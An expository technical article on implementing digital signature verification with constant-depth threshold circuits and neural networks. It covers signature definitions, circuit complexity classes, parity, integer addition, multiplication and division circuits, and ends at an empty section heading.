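# Implementing digital signature verification in constant-depth threshold circuits and neural networks

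## What a signature check computes and how circuits are measured

A digital signature is a string of bits, sent with a message, that lets anyone check who signed the message and whether somebody has altered it since. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea in 1976. The signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which others can use to check signatures but not to make them. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the current standard for United States federal agencies, covers signatures on email, electronic funds transfers and software, among other things.

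A signature check is a fixed computation that takes the bits of a message and a signature and outputs 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. Engineers can build it from logic gates or from threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a fixed number. An artificial neuron does nearly the same thing as a threshold gate, so a large enough neural network can contain a signature check. The network's behaviour can then depend on whether its input carries a valid signature. The size needed depends on the signature scheme and on how efficiently the builder arranges the gates.

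### Signing and checking

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. In the notation of MIT's *Digital Signatures* (2023), a set of course notes, they are:

- Gen(λ) → (sk, vk). Key generation takes a security parameter λ, which sets the key length, and returns a signing key sk and a verification key vk.
- Sign(sk, m) → σ. Signing takes the signing key and a message m, and returns a signature σ.
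- Ver(vk, m, σ) → 0 or 1. Verification accepts or rejects.

Ver must accept every signature that Sign makes with the matching key. Key generation has to use randomness, since otherwise anyone could rerun it and obtain the signing key. Verification generally needs no randomness, so a fixed circuit can do it.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) gave the standard definition of security for signature schemes in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. They ranked attackers by what they get to see, from those who know only the verification key to those who can have the signer sign any messages they like, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures. The strongest attack is realistic, since a notary, for example, signs more or less whatever people bring in. They also ranked the ways of breaking a scheme, from recovering the signing key down to producing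 one valid signature on one new message, even a meaningless one. A scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker of the strongest kind, even after seeing many signatures, can produce a valid one on a new message, except with negligible probability.

Resending an old message with its old signature is not forgery, because the message is not new, and the check will accept it. Nobody has proved any scheme unforgeable outright. As MIT's notes point out, no signature scheme exists if P = NP, so every proof of security starts from an assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

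In Diffie and Hellman's original design, the signer publishes a function f that is easy to compute but that only the signer can invert, and anyone can check a signature σ on a message m by testing whether f(σ) = m. Goldwasser and colleagues described how an attacker can forge a signature by picking σ at random, computing f(σ), and calling the result the message. RSA, an early scheme of this type that is still standard, has a further weakness in its plain form. The product of two messages' signatures is a valid signature on the product of the messages, so an attacker who has two signatures can compute a third.

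Practical schemes deal with both problems by hashing the message first. A hash function h turns a message of any length into a short digest, of 256 bits for example, and the signer signs h(m) instead of m. An attacker who starts from a random σ now gets a random digest, and still has to find a message that hashes to it. To see that hashing does no harm, suppose someone forges a signature on a new message. If its digest equals that of a message the signer has already signed, the forger has found two messages with the same hash. If the digest is new, the forger has broken the underlying scheme. According to MIT's notes, essentially all schemes in practical use hash before signing. A circuit for the check therefore has to compute the hash and test an arithmetic relation between the digest, the signature and the verification key.

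### Why the key is a constant and not a password

Ver takes a verification key, a message and a signature as inputs. In a circuit that serves a single signer, the key never changes, so the builder can fix it in the circuit and leave only the message and the signature as inputs. This saves a good deal of computation, because the builder can compute in advance any values that depend only on the key, such as the powers of 2 modulo an RSA modulus, and write them into the weights.

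For comparison, a stored password is also a constant inside a circuit. One threshold gate can recognise the string 101 if the three input bits have weights +1, −1 and +1 and the threshold is 2, since only 101 reaches that sum. But anyone who reads the weights can work out the password from their signs. Storing a hash instead hides the password from such a reader if it is hard to guess, but anyone who sees the password entered once can reuse it with any message.

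Reading the weights of a signature check reveals only the verification key, since the signing key is not in the circuit. The attacker in the definition of unforgeability has the verification key from the start and still cannot sign a new message. This does not protect against an attacker who can change the weights, since they can substitute a verification key of their own.

### Threshold gates, size and depth

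A threshold gate has input bits x₁, …, xₙ, a fixed weight for each, and a fixed threshold t. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise. Kayal and Hegde (2015), in *Topics in Complexity Theory*, give the settings that turn it into the familiar logic gates:

| Gate | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OR of n bits | all 1 | 1 |
| AND of n bits | all 1 | n |
| NOT of one bit | −1 | 0 |
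| MAJORITY of n bits | all 1 | n/2 |

This version of majority outputs 1 on a tie. Other definitions require more than half of the inputs to be 1, which makes the threshold ⌊n/2⌋ + 1. A NOT operation rarely needs its own gate, because the next gate can use 1 − x in place of x by flipping the sign of x's weight and shifting the threshold.

A threshold circuit is a set of threshold gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Weighted sums between layers don't add to the depth, because the next gate can include them in its own weighted sum. The number of wires is a separate measure and is often much larger than the number of gates.

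One circuit has a fixed number of inputs. To speak of inputs of every length, complexity theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and sort problems by how the circuits grow. Three classes matter for signatures:

- NC0 allows constant depth and gates with at most two inputs, as Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, define it. At depth d, an output bit can depend on at most 2^d input bits.
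- AC0 allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, again at constant depth, with size growing no faster than some fixed power of n.
- TC0 is the same with threshold gates. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe its circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

A complete signature check for long messages cannot be in NC0. Its single output bit would ignore most of the message, so the old signature would still pass if an ignored bit were flipped. The limit comes from the number of wires into each gate. In *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection*, Ribeiro, Ilic and Sousa (2026) design circuits for brain-inspired chips. They point out that if each gate takes at most F inputs, an output that depends on n bits needs a depth of about the base-F logarithm of n. With two inputs per gate, a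 circuit needs at least 12 layers to connect every bit of a 256-bit digest and a 2,048-bit signature to the same output.

A circuit family can also be impossible for any algorithm to generate, even if each circuit is tiny. For example, the circuit for length n could be a single gate that always outputs 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and always outputs 0 if it does not. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) explains that theorists usually exclude such cases by requiring the family to be uniform, meaning that a very simple algorithm can generate all the circuits. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) requires a machine that can output any chosen bit of the circuit's description using working memory proportional only to log n.

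### Parity in two layers

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Parity is common in computer arithmetic. For example, the last digit of a sum of binary numbers is the parity of their last digits. It also separates the circuit classes, because some can compute it and others cannot.

A single threshold gate cannot compute parity. As Hajnal, Maass and colleagues (1993) observed in *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth*, raising one input from 0 to 1 always moves a gate's sum in the same direction, whereas its effect on parity depends on the other bits. Their two-layer circuit uses a pair of gates for each odd number s up to n. One gate tests whether at least s inputs are 1, and the other tests whether at most s are. Both gates output 1 when exactly s inputs are 1, and otherwise only one does. The output gate therefore only has to test whether the first layer outputs more 1s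 than there are pairs, which happens exactly when the number of 1s in the input is odd.

For n = 3 the odd numbers are 1 and 3, which gives four gates in the first layer and an output gate with threshold 3:

| Ones in the input | At least 1 | At most 1 | At least 3 | At most 3 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
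| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The same trick works for any function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, and the number of gates grows in proportion to n.

The parity circuit can be smaller if the input bits may also feed the output gate directly. The first layer then has gates that test for at least 2, at least 4, at least 6 ones, and so on. The number of these gates that output 1 is half the number of ones in the input, rounded down. The output gate subtracts twice that number from the number of ones, which leaves the parity. For n = 3 this takes two gates instead of five. For n = 2,048 it takes 1,025 gates but about 2.1 million wires, because each of the 1,024 gates in the first layer is wired to every input bit. If wires may run only from one layer to the next, copying the inputs forward takes another 2,048 gates, which triples the gate count.

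Paturi and Saks (1990), in *On Threshold Circuits for Parity*, proved that any two-layer threshold circuit for parity whose weights stay below a fixed power of n needs at least on the order of n²/log² n wires. Deeper circuits need fewer wires, and at a depth of around log log n the number is proportional to n.

Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need far more gates to compute parity. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that, for every fixed depth d of at least 2, the number of gates needed grows exponentially in n^(1/(d−1)). Parity is therefore in TC0 but not in AC0. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a proof of this bound that a computer checks line by line.

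### What a class does not settle

A circuit of AND and OR gates can compute the parity of 2,048 bits in eight layers with 37,677 gates, not counting NOT gates. It splits the bits into blocks of eight and computes each block's parity by brute force, with one AND gate for each of the 128 odd patterns and an OR gate on top. Repeating this reduces the 2,048 bits to 256, then 32, then 4, then 1. The theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out a circuit of this size for 2,048 bits.

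Knowing that a problem is in TC0 can be just as misleading, because the definition requires only that the problem have circuits of some constant depth and of size at most some fixed power of n, without specifying the constant or the power. At n = 2,048, n² is about 4 million and n¹⁰ is about 10³³. At this length, a constant depth of 50 is also worse than a depth of log₂ n, which is 11.

The circuit classes do not distinguish between functions on a fixed number of bits, because any function of k bits has a two-layer circuit with at most 2^k + 1 gates. The circuit has one gate for each input that the function accepts, built like the gate that recognised 101, and an OR gate that joins them. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) describes a single circuit as merely equivalent to a lookup table, so the theory studies families of circuits instead. For a signature scheme with a 256-bit digest and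 one valid signature per digest, the table would need about 10⁷⁷ gates. Anyone could copy the valid signatures from its weights, and the builder would need the signing key, or some way of forging signatures, to write them down.

The definition of a gate can change how many layers a circuit needs. Hajnal and colleagues keep the weights below a fixed power of n, while Goldberg and colleagues allow any real numbers. Both conventions give the same class, TC0, because a few extra layers of small-weight gates can replace gates with large weights. Those extra layers may determine whether a signature check fits into a network with a set number of layers. Hajnal and colleagues found that with small weights, even a simple function, the parity of the bitwise AND of two strings, needs exponentially many gates in two layers but only a modest number in three.

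Nearly all counts of this kind are upper bounds. They describe the best circuit anyone has designed, and a better one may exist. Proving that none does is very hard. According to Goldberg and colleagues, complexity theorists were still trying, as of October 2026, to show that even one explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates in two threshold layers. So nobody can yet rule out a small two-layer circuit, with weights of any size, for checking RSA signatures, though one seems unlikely.

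Knowing that a signature check lies in TC0 is a reason to look for a shallow circuit, but little more. To find how many layers and gates a check with a 2,048-bit key takes, a designer has to choose a signature scheme, build its arithmetic and hash function from threshold gates, convert the gates into neurons, and count the result.

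## Adding and multiplying integers with threshold gates

Checking an RSA signature involves multiplying numbers that are typically 2,048 bits long. The schoolbook method adds shifted copies of one of the numbers. A threshold gate adds its weighted inputs but outputs only whether the total reaches the threshold. The next step requires the total in binary, and a large share of a multiplier's gates are used to compute those digits.

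### Reading one digit of a sum

Take a weighted sum s of bits that always lies between 0 and 7. In binary it has a 4s digit, a 2s digit and a 1s digit. The 4s digit is 1 when s is at least 4, which a single gate can test. The 2s digit is 1 when s is 2, 3, 6 or 7. Three gates can test whether s is at least 2, at least 4 and at least 6. If [s ≥ 2] stands for the output of the first gate, and so on, the 2s digit equals

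[s ≥ 2] − [s ≥ 4] + [s ≥ 6].

An output gate with weights +1, −1 and +1 and threshold 1 turns this into a bit. The 1s digit takes seven tests. It is the parity of s, so this circuit is similar to the parity circuits described earlier.

Parekh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication*, state the general rule. If the sum has l binary digits, two layers with 2^k + 1 gates can compute the kth digit from the left. That digit is 1 on every second interval of length 2^(l−k), and there are 2^k such intervals. The first layer has a gate for the upper end of each, and the output gate combines them. (The sum never reaches the end of the top interval, so a builder can leave that gate out.)

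Digits of the same sum can share tests, so all three digits of s need only seven tests in total. The expression above is always exactly 0 or 1, so the next layer can use it directly, and reading a digit in the middle of a circuit takes one layer instead of two.

### Why the direct method fails

Suppose a circuit adds 2,048 numbers of 2,048 bits each. The sum has up to 2,059 bits. Under the general rule, computing the leftmost bit takes 3 gates, but computing the rightmost takes 2^2059 + 1.

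The digit worth 2^j doesn't depend on any column further left, because those columns only add multiples of 2^(j+1), so the circuit can ignore them. The rest of the sum is below 2,048 × 2^(j+1), which leaves at most 4,095 multiples of 2^j to test and requires only a modest number of gates.

Each gate now has to weight every bit by its place value, which goes up to 2^2047, a number with 617 decimal digits. The 32-bit floating-point format common in neural networks can represent all integers exactly only up to 2^24, about 17 million. So the direct method needs either exponentially many gates or exponentially large weights.

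### Adding in blocks

The circuit can add m numbers a few columns at a time. The builder divides the columns into blocks of b, choosing b so that 2^b is at least m. For 2,048 numbers, b is 11.

Within a block, each number contributes at most 2^b − 1, so the block's total is less than 2^(2b) and has at most 2b digits. The right-hand b digits fit in the block's own columns, and the left-hand b digits occupy the columns of the next block to the left. Joining all the right-hand halves gives one number, and joining all the left-hand halves, shifted one block to the left, gives another. These two numbers have the same sum as the original m numbers.

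This step takes one layer of tests with weights of at most 2^(b−1), which is 1,024 in the example. With the shortcut of ignoring columns further left, it needs about two tests per bit of the original numbers.

Adding the last two numbers is a matter of carries. A carry enters column j when some column i to its right contains two 1s and every column between them contains exactly one. At most one column i can meet this condition for a given j, since any column further right would have column i, with its two 1s, in the way. That allows a circuit with three layers:

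1. For each column, two gates test whether it contains at least one 1 and whether it contains two.
2. For each pair of columns i and j, a gate tests whether a carry starts in i and reaches j. The carry into j is the sum of these outputs, which is 0 or 1.
3. Each digit of the answer is the number of 1s in its column, plus the carry in, minus twice the carry out.

None of these weights is larger than 2. Siu and Bruck, in *Neural Computing with Small Weights*, proved that two layers of small-weight gates are enough to add two numbers. Their proof, which is less direct, represents the comparison of two numbers as a polynomial and shows that a much shorter polynomial approximates it closely enough.

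### Multiplying 5 by 6

To multiply x by y, a circuit adds a copy of x for each 1 in y, shifted left to match that 1's position. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 6 is 110. The 1s in 110 stand for 4 and 2, so the copies are 10100 (20) and 1010 (10), which add up to 11110 (30). Because the positions of the 1s in y depend on the input, the circuit needs an AND gate for every pair of a digit of x and a digit of y, which makes nine AND gates for three-digit numbers.

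The table traces a five-layer circuit for three-digit numbers, with blocks of two columns. Multiplying 5 × 6 produces no carries, so the table also includes 7 × 7.

| Layer | What it computes | 5 × 6 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Products of digits (number of 1s in each column) | 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 2 3 2 1 |
| 2 | Total of each block | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 7, 5 |
| | The two numbers that remain | 011110 and 000000 (30 and 0) | 011101 and 010100 (29 and 20) |
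| 3 | Number of 1s in each column | 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 2 1 2 0 1 |
| 4 | Carry into each column | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 5 | Digits of the product | 011110 (30) | 110001 (49) |

In 7 × 7, for example, the rightmost block has one 1 in its 1s column and two 1s in its 2s column, for a total of 5, or 101 in binary. The 01 stays in the block and the leading 1 carries into the next block.

For two 2,048-bit numbers, the same design has about 4.2 million AND gates, 8 million tests on block totals and 8.4 million gates for carries. The total is roughly 21 million gates in five layers, with no weight above 1,024. The design needs far more wires, about 95 billion, because a test in one of the middle blocks may read more than 20,000 bits.

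A circuit that doesn't need the product in binary can stop after the first layer, because the product is already a weighted sum of the AND gates' outputs, which a later gate can use directly. Parekh and colleagues rely on such one-layer products to keep their matrix circuits shallow.

### Three layers are enough

In *Constant Depth Reducibility*, Chandra, Stockmeyer and Vishkin (1984) used constant-depth circuits to reduce problems such as parity, sorting and multiplication to one another. Their work made it possible to multiply integers with constant-depth threshold circuits. Siu and Bruck reduced the depth to four. Replacing the three-layer adder in the five-layer circuit above with Siu and Bruck's two-layer adder also gives a depth of four. Other researchers showed that a four-layer multiplier needs only on the order of n² gates, and Siu and Roychowdhury later reduced the depth to three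 in *Optimal Depth Neural Networks for Multiplication and Related Problems*.

The three-layer circuit starts from the direct method, including its large weights. The first layer computes the products of digits, the second tests the sums, and the third combines the tests into digits. For 2,048-bit numbers this takes only about 13 million gates, but the weights in the second layer go up to 2^4094. Siu and Roychowdhury removed these large weights with a theorem from Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov, in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates*. The theorem lets small-weight gates replace large-weight ones with one extra layer, or with none if the output gates already have small weights, as they do here. Siu and Bruck had needed three small-weight layers to replace a single large-weight gate, and they estimated that applying the earlier results directly would take about 13 layers.

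Goldmann and colleagues proved only that the small-weight circuit exists. Goldmann and Karpinski, in *Simulating Threshold Circuits by Majority Circuits*, showed how to build it. The gate has to find out whether a sum with huge weights is positive or negative. Their construction works as follows:

1. For each possible size of the sum, from 1 up to the largest power of 2 it can reach, scale the weights down to match and round them off. At the right scale, the scaled sum falls in a known narrow range.
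2. Replace each scaled weight by its remainder modulo a prime p, which makes all the weights small.
3. Test whether the new sum lies in the narrow range, give or take a multiple of p. At the right scale this reveals the sign, and at the wrong scales the result is usually 0.
4. Rounding and remainders sometimes give a wrong answer, so repeat the procedure with many primes, and with the original weights multiplied by many different constants. Add up the results and take the sign.

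The procedure takes two layers because all the tests sit in one layer and a single gate adds them up. But the number of wires needed to replace one gate grows as the twelfth power of the number of bits in its weights or the number of its inputs, whichever is larger. For a gate with 2,048 inputs and 2,048-bit weights, that is about 5 × 10³⁹ wires, before any constant factor. The three-layer multiplier with small weights therefore matters for theory, but anyone building one would do better with four, five or more layers.

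### Two layers are too few

Adding many numbers requires at least two layers, because the last bit of the sum is a parity, which a single threshold gate cannot compute. Siu and Roychowdhury showed that two layers are enough. Hajnal and colleagues showed that a two-layer circuit with small weights needs exponentially many gates to multiply integers.

Their proof uses multiplication to compute the parity of the bitwise AND of two strings, which they had shown to need exponential size in two small-weight layers. For example, a₁a₂a₃ is spread out as a₁0a₂0a₃, and b₁b₂b₃ is reversed and spread out as b₃0b₂0b₁. When these are multiplied as binary numbers, the middle column adds up to a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃. The zeros keep carries from reaching that column, so the middle digit of the product is the parity of this sum. Longer strings need more zeros, about log₂ n between neighbouring bits. Since any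 multiplication circuit can compute this parity, it must be at least as large as the smallest circuit for the parity.

The parity is hard for two layers because no small-weight gate predicts it much better than chance. If the output gate is right on every input, at least one first-layer gate must match the parity more often than chance, by a margin that grows as the output gate's total weight shrinks. But a first-layer gate with small weights depends on the first string only through its weighted sum, which has few possible values. The gate therefore sorts the pairs of strings into a few large groups, and a lemma about such groups shows that in each one the parity is 0 about as often as it is 1. The gate's advantage is tiny, so the output gate needs exponentially many first-layer gates.

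The inputs to a 2,048-bit multiplier can hold strings of 255 bits. By this argument, a two-layer circuit needs more than 10²³ gates if no weight exceeds a million, compared with about 21 million gates for the five-layer circuit. Hajnal and colleagues also proved a weaker exponential bound that holds when the first layer's weights can be any size but the output gate's weights are still limited.

### Fewer wires for more layers

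Three layers may be the minimum, but a circuit with more layers can have far fewer wires. Reif and Tate quantified this tradeoff in *On Threshold Circuits and Polynomial Computation*. They started from a constant-depth circuit by Nicholas Pippenger that adds m numbers of n bits with on the order of nm² wires. They then arranged the additions in a tree where each node adds about m^ε numbers, for a chosen constant ε between 0 and 1. The tree has about 1/ε levels and reduces the number of wires to the order of nm^(1+ε).

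In the 2,048-bit multiplier, adding the shifted copies in one step accounts for about 72 billion of the 95 billion wires. The circuit can instead add the copies in 32 groups of 64, reducing each group to two numbers, and then reduce the resulting 64 numbers to two. This adds two layers but cuts the wires for the additions to about 2 billion. The carries then use the most wires, at 23 billion, and grouping columns in a similar way can reduce that number too.

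The schoolbook method forms n² products of digits. Reif and Tate avoided this with the discrete Fourier transform. Their circuit cuts each number into blocks and treats the blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial. It then evaluates both polynomials at a set of points, multiplies the values pair by pair, and recovers the coefficients of the product. The arithmetic is modulo a number of the form 2^N + 1, so the multiplications inside the transform are by powers of 2, which are shifts and need no gates.

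The resulting multiplier for n-bit numbers has on the order of n^(1+ε)/ε wires and a depth on the order of 1/ε³. The depth is 8 times some constant for ε = 0.5 and 64 times that constant for ε = 0.25. The paper does not calculate the constant. A network with a few dozen layers may not be deep enough to benefit.

### Remainders modulo a small number

Signature checks do most of their arithmetic modulo some number q, keeping only the remainder after division by q. If q is small and fixed, this is simple. Suppose a number is a weighted sum of n bits. The builder can replace each weight in advance by its own remainder modulo q, which leaves the answer unchanged. The new sum, s, is at most n(q − 1), and the remainder is

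s − q([s ≥ q] + [s ≥ 2q] + [s ≥ 3q] + …).

This takes one layer with fewer than n gates, and the result is a weighted sum that the next layer can use directly.

For example, to reduce the product 30 modulo 7, the circuit replaces the place values 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 with their remainders modulo 7, which are 2, 1, 4, 2 and 1. In binary, 30 is 11110, so the new sum is 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 9. The sum is at most 10 for any five-bit number, so a single gate that tests whether it is at least 7 is enough, and the remainder is 9 − 7 = 2. For a 2,048-bit number and a 12-bit q, the circuit needs fewer than 2,048 gates, with weights below 4,096.

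If the next step needs the remainder in binary, a second layer can compute the digits, because each digit is 1 on certain intervals of s. The first layer then needs up to n(q − 1) tests, which is practical only when q is small. Sums modulo q in lattice signatures have this form. An RSA modulus is about 2,048 bits long, so the reduced weights would be as unwieldy as those in the direct method of addition, and the circuit has to perform an actual division.

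## Dividing, and multiplying many integers, in constant depth

A circuit can divide by multiplying by the divisor's reciprocal, which the builder can compute in advance if the divisor is a constant. If the divisor is an input, the circuit has to compute the reciprocal itself, and the known way to do that in constant depth involves multiplying many integers.

Multiplying integers in pairs takes fewer rounds than multiplying them one after another, where each multiplication needs the previous result. To multiply 2,048 integers of 2,048 bits each, a circuit can multiply them two by two, then do the same with the 1,024 products, and so on for 11 rounds. With the five-layer multiplier, this takes 55 layers and about 4 × 10¹³ gates. The depth is still not constant, because the number of rounds grows with the number of integers.

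Adding many integers is easier than multiplying them, since one layer can reduce a sum of thousands of integers to a sum of two. Logarithms turn products into sums, and Beame, Cook and Hoover (1986), in *Log Depth Circuits for Division and Related Problems*, based their circuits on logarithms modulo small primes, which are small whole numbers. Ordinary logarithms are real numbers, and a circuit would need millions of digits of each to recover a product exactly.

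### Multiplying 4, 6 and 4

The builder picks a list of distinct small primes with product M. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders of an integer from 0 to M − 1 modulo these primes determine the integer. This list of remainders is its Chinese remainder representation. Multiplying two numbers in this form means multiplying their remainders separately for each prime, with no carries between primes.

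Every prime p has a generator, a number g whose powers modulo p are all the values from 1 to p − 1. The discrete logarithm of a value is the exponent that produces it from g. Modulo 5 with g = 2, for example, 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the discrete logarithm of 3 is 3.

For each prime, the circuit does the following:

1. Compute the remainder of each integer.
2. Replace each remainder by its discrete logarithm.
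3. Add the logarithms and reduce the sum modulo p − 1, because g^(p−1) is 1.
4. Look up the value that has this logarithm. It is the remainder of the product.

The table shows the steps for 4 × 6 × 4 with the primes 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 105.

| | Modulo 3 | Modulo 5 | Modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders of 4, 6 and 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 4, 1, 4 | 4, 6, 4 |
| Generator | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Discrete logarithms | 0, none, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 4, 3, 4 |
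| Sum | none | 4 | 11 |
| Sum modulo p − 1 | none | 0 | 5 |
| Remainder of the product | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Zero has no logarithm, because no power of g is 0 modulo p. If any remainder is 0, the whole product is 0 modulo p, so the builder can assign 0 a made-up logarithm larger than any possible sum of the other logarithms and have the last step return 0 for every sum that large.

Beame and colleagues also allow powers of primes as moduli, where some nonzero numbers, such as 6 modulo 9, have no logarithm. For modulus 9, their circuit divides out the factors of 3, counts them separately, and uses logarithms for what is left.

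Looking up a value in a table takes one layer. If v is the remainder modulo 5, its discrete logarithm is

[v ≥ 2] + 2[v ≥ 3] − [v ≥ 4]

for every v from 1 to 4. Any function of a small whole number has a formula like this, with one test for each place where the function changes. The number need not be a remainder. A weighted sum of input bits works too, so a single layer can go from the bits of an integer to its logarithm, and a second layer can go from the sum of the logarithms to the remainder of the product.

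### Converting back to binary

The remainders of the product are now 0, 1 and 5. To turn them into a number, the builder stores the constants 70, 21 and 15. Each of these leaves a remainder of 1 modulo one of the primes and 0 modulo the other two. The product is

0 × 70 + 1 × 21 + 5 × 15 = 96.

The sum is often too large. For example, the remainders of 59 are 2, 4 and 3, which give 140 + 84 + 45 = 269, or 59 plus two copies of M = 105. The number of extra copies of M is called the rank, and the circuit has to compute it before it can subtract them.

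The rank is the whole part of 269/105, but the circuit doesn't have to divide to find it. As fractions of 105, the constants 70, 21 and 15 are 2/3, 1/5 and 1/7, so

269/105 = 2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/5 + 3 × 1/7 = 2.56…

The builder can store these fractions rounded to a few digits. Rounding could give the wrong rank if the sum were very close to a whole number, so the builder can add primes until M is at least four times the largest possible product. The part after the decimal point is then always below a quarter, and a rough sum is enough to find the rank.

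Together, these steps multiply any number of integers in seven layers. The first two layers produce the remainders of the product. The third layer adds up the stored constants in blocks, leaving two numbers, and finds the rank. The surplus copies of M make a third number, and the fourth layer reduces the three numbers to two. The last three layers add those two.

Reducing the depth this way takes many more gates. The product of 2,048 integers of 2,048 bits each can have up to 4.2 million bits, so M has to be at least that long. That takes about 210,000 primes, the largest around 2.9 million. The first layer needs a table for every pair of an integer and a prime, and together these tables take about 10¹⁸ gates, some 30,000 times as many as in the 55-layer circuit.

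### Converting without storing M

The method above uses M and constants nearly as long as M. An ordinary program can compute them once, when the circuit is built. Theorists wanted to know whether a much simpler algorithm could generate the circuit, and for years M was the obstacle. *Uniform Circuits for Division* (Allender, Barrington and Hesse, 2001) gives a conversion that never needs M in binary. It simplifies earlier work by Andrew Chiu, George Davida and Bruce Litow.

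It begins by comparing numbers using the fractions, because the remainders don't directly show which number is larger. For 96, the remainders are 0, 1 and 5, and the fractions add up to 0.914…. For 59, the remainders are 2, 4 and 3, and the fractions add up to 2.561…. Dropping the whole parts leaves 96/105 and 59/105, so 96 is larger. The circuit needs the fractions to many binary digits, but these are easy to get because, for an odd prime p, the kth binary digit of 1/p is the last binary digit of 2^k modulo p. For p = 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4 and 1, repeating, which end in 0, 0 and 1 in binary, so 1/7 is 0.001001… in binary.

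A circuit that can compare numbers can also add a prime to the list. To find 96 modulo 11 from the remainders 0, 1 and 5, it tries all 11 possible remainders. Each one, combined with the three known remainders, represents a different number below 1,155, and only 8 gives a number below 105.

The circuit can then divide by a product of distinct primes from the list. To divide 96 by 15, it uses the remainders modulo 3 and 5 to build a small number that agrees with 96 modulo 15, in this case 6. Subtracting 6 leaves 90, an exact multiple of 15. Exact division is simple with remainders. Modulo 7, for example, the circuit just multiplies by the inverse of 15. The quotient is 6. For 59, the circuit subtracts 44 instead of 14, so it gets a quotient of 1 instead of 3. The error is never large, and the circuit finds the right quotient by comparing 59 with nearby multiples of 15.

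Finding a number's binary digits requires dividing it by powers of 2, but 4 and 8 are not products of distinct primes. Allender and colleagues therefore replace each division by 2 with a multiplication by (A + 1)/2 and a division by A, where A is a product of new odd primes and is larger than M. To halve 96 with A = 11 × 13 = 143, the circuit multiplies 96 by 72 and divides by 143, which gives 48.3…, and rounds down to 48. Repeating this with a different A each time divides by 4, 8 and so on. The rounded result is at most one too high, and another comparison corrects any error. The last binary digit of 96 is 96 − 2 × 48 = 0, and the other digits are found in the same way.

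### Division from powers

Suppose a circuit has to divide x by y, and y has j binary digits. Let u = 1 − y/2^j, which is at most 1/2. Then

1/y = (1 + u + u² + u³ + …) / 2^j.

Each additional term at least halves the error. Each power of u is a shifted power of the integer 2^j − y, so a circuit that multiplies many integers can compute all the powers in parallel.

If the circuit divides 98 by 7, for example, j is 3 and u is 1/8. One term gives 98/8 = 12.25, two give 13.78, three give 13.97 and four give 13.997. The sum never reaches 14, so rounding down gives 13 no matter how many terms the circuit uses. Once the error is below 1, the quotient is either the rounded value or one more, so Beame and colleagues add a final test of whether the amount left over is less than the divisor. Here 98 − 13 × 7 = 7, which is not less than 7, so the quotient is 14.

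In *Low-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits and the Bit-Complexity of Straight Line Programs*, Allender, Balaji and Datta avoid the test by approximating (x + 1)/y instead. If the approximation is too low by less than 1/y, it lies between x/y and (x + 1)/y. No whole number lies strictly between those two, so rounding down always gives the quotient of x by y. In the example, 99/7 is 14.14, and three terms give 14.12, which rounds down to 14. This method requires a more accurate reciprocal.

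Dividing a 4,096-bit number by a 2,048-bit one takes about 2,049 terms with the final test. The highest power has about 4.2 million bits, so the circuit again needs about 210,000 primes. It can add the terms as lists of remainders, so it only has to convert one number to binary.

Beame and colleagues also showed that division can compute powers. For example, dividing 10¹⁰ by 98 gives 102,040,816, and its digits in pairs are 1, 02, 04, 08 and 16, the first powers of 2. This works because 98 is 100 − 2, so the series for its reciprocal puts each power of 2 two decimal places after the last. A circuit can get products from squares, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and parities from products. Division is therefore outside AC0, and a constant-depth circuit of reasonable size needs threshold gates to compute it.

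### Remainders modulo a fixed number

The remainder of x modulo N is x − qN, where q is the quotient rounded down. In a circuit for a single RSA verification key, N is a constant, so the builder can store its reciprocal and the circuit needs no power series or small primes. Beame and colleagues also use stored reciprocals to make their powering circuits smaller.

For a 4,096-bit x, such as the product of two 2,048-bit numbers, and a 2,048-bit N, the steps are:

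1. Multiply x by the stored reciprocal and keep the whole part, q. Because the reciprocal is a constant, this needs no AND gates, only the addition of shifted copies of x. Adding in blocks and then adding the last two numbers takes four layers.
2. Compute x − qN, and also x − (q + 1)N in case q is one too small. Both are again sums of shifted copies, so they take another four layers side by side.
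3. Keep the second result if it is not negative, and the first if it is. This takes one layer.

That makes nine layers and roughly 40 million gates. With Allender, Balaji and Datta's method, the quotient is always right, so the circuit can leave out the third step and half of the second. The stored reciprocal has to be twice as long, and the circuit has eight layers and about 55 million gates. Both circuits are far smaller than one that divides by an arbitrary number, and a check that raises a signature to a power modulo N would use one of them.

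### How simple an algorithm can generate the circuits

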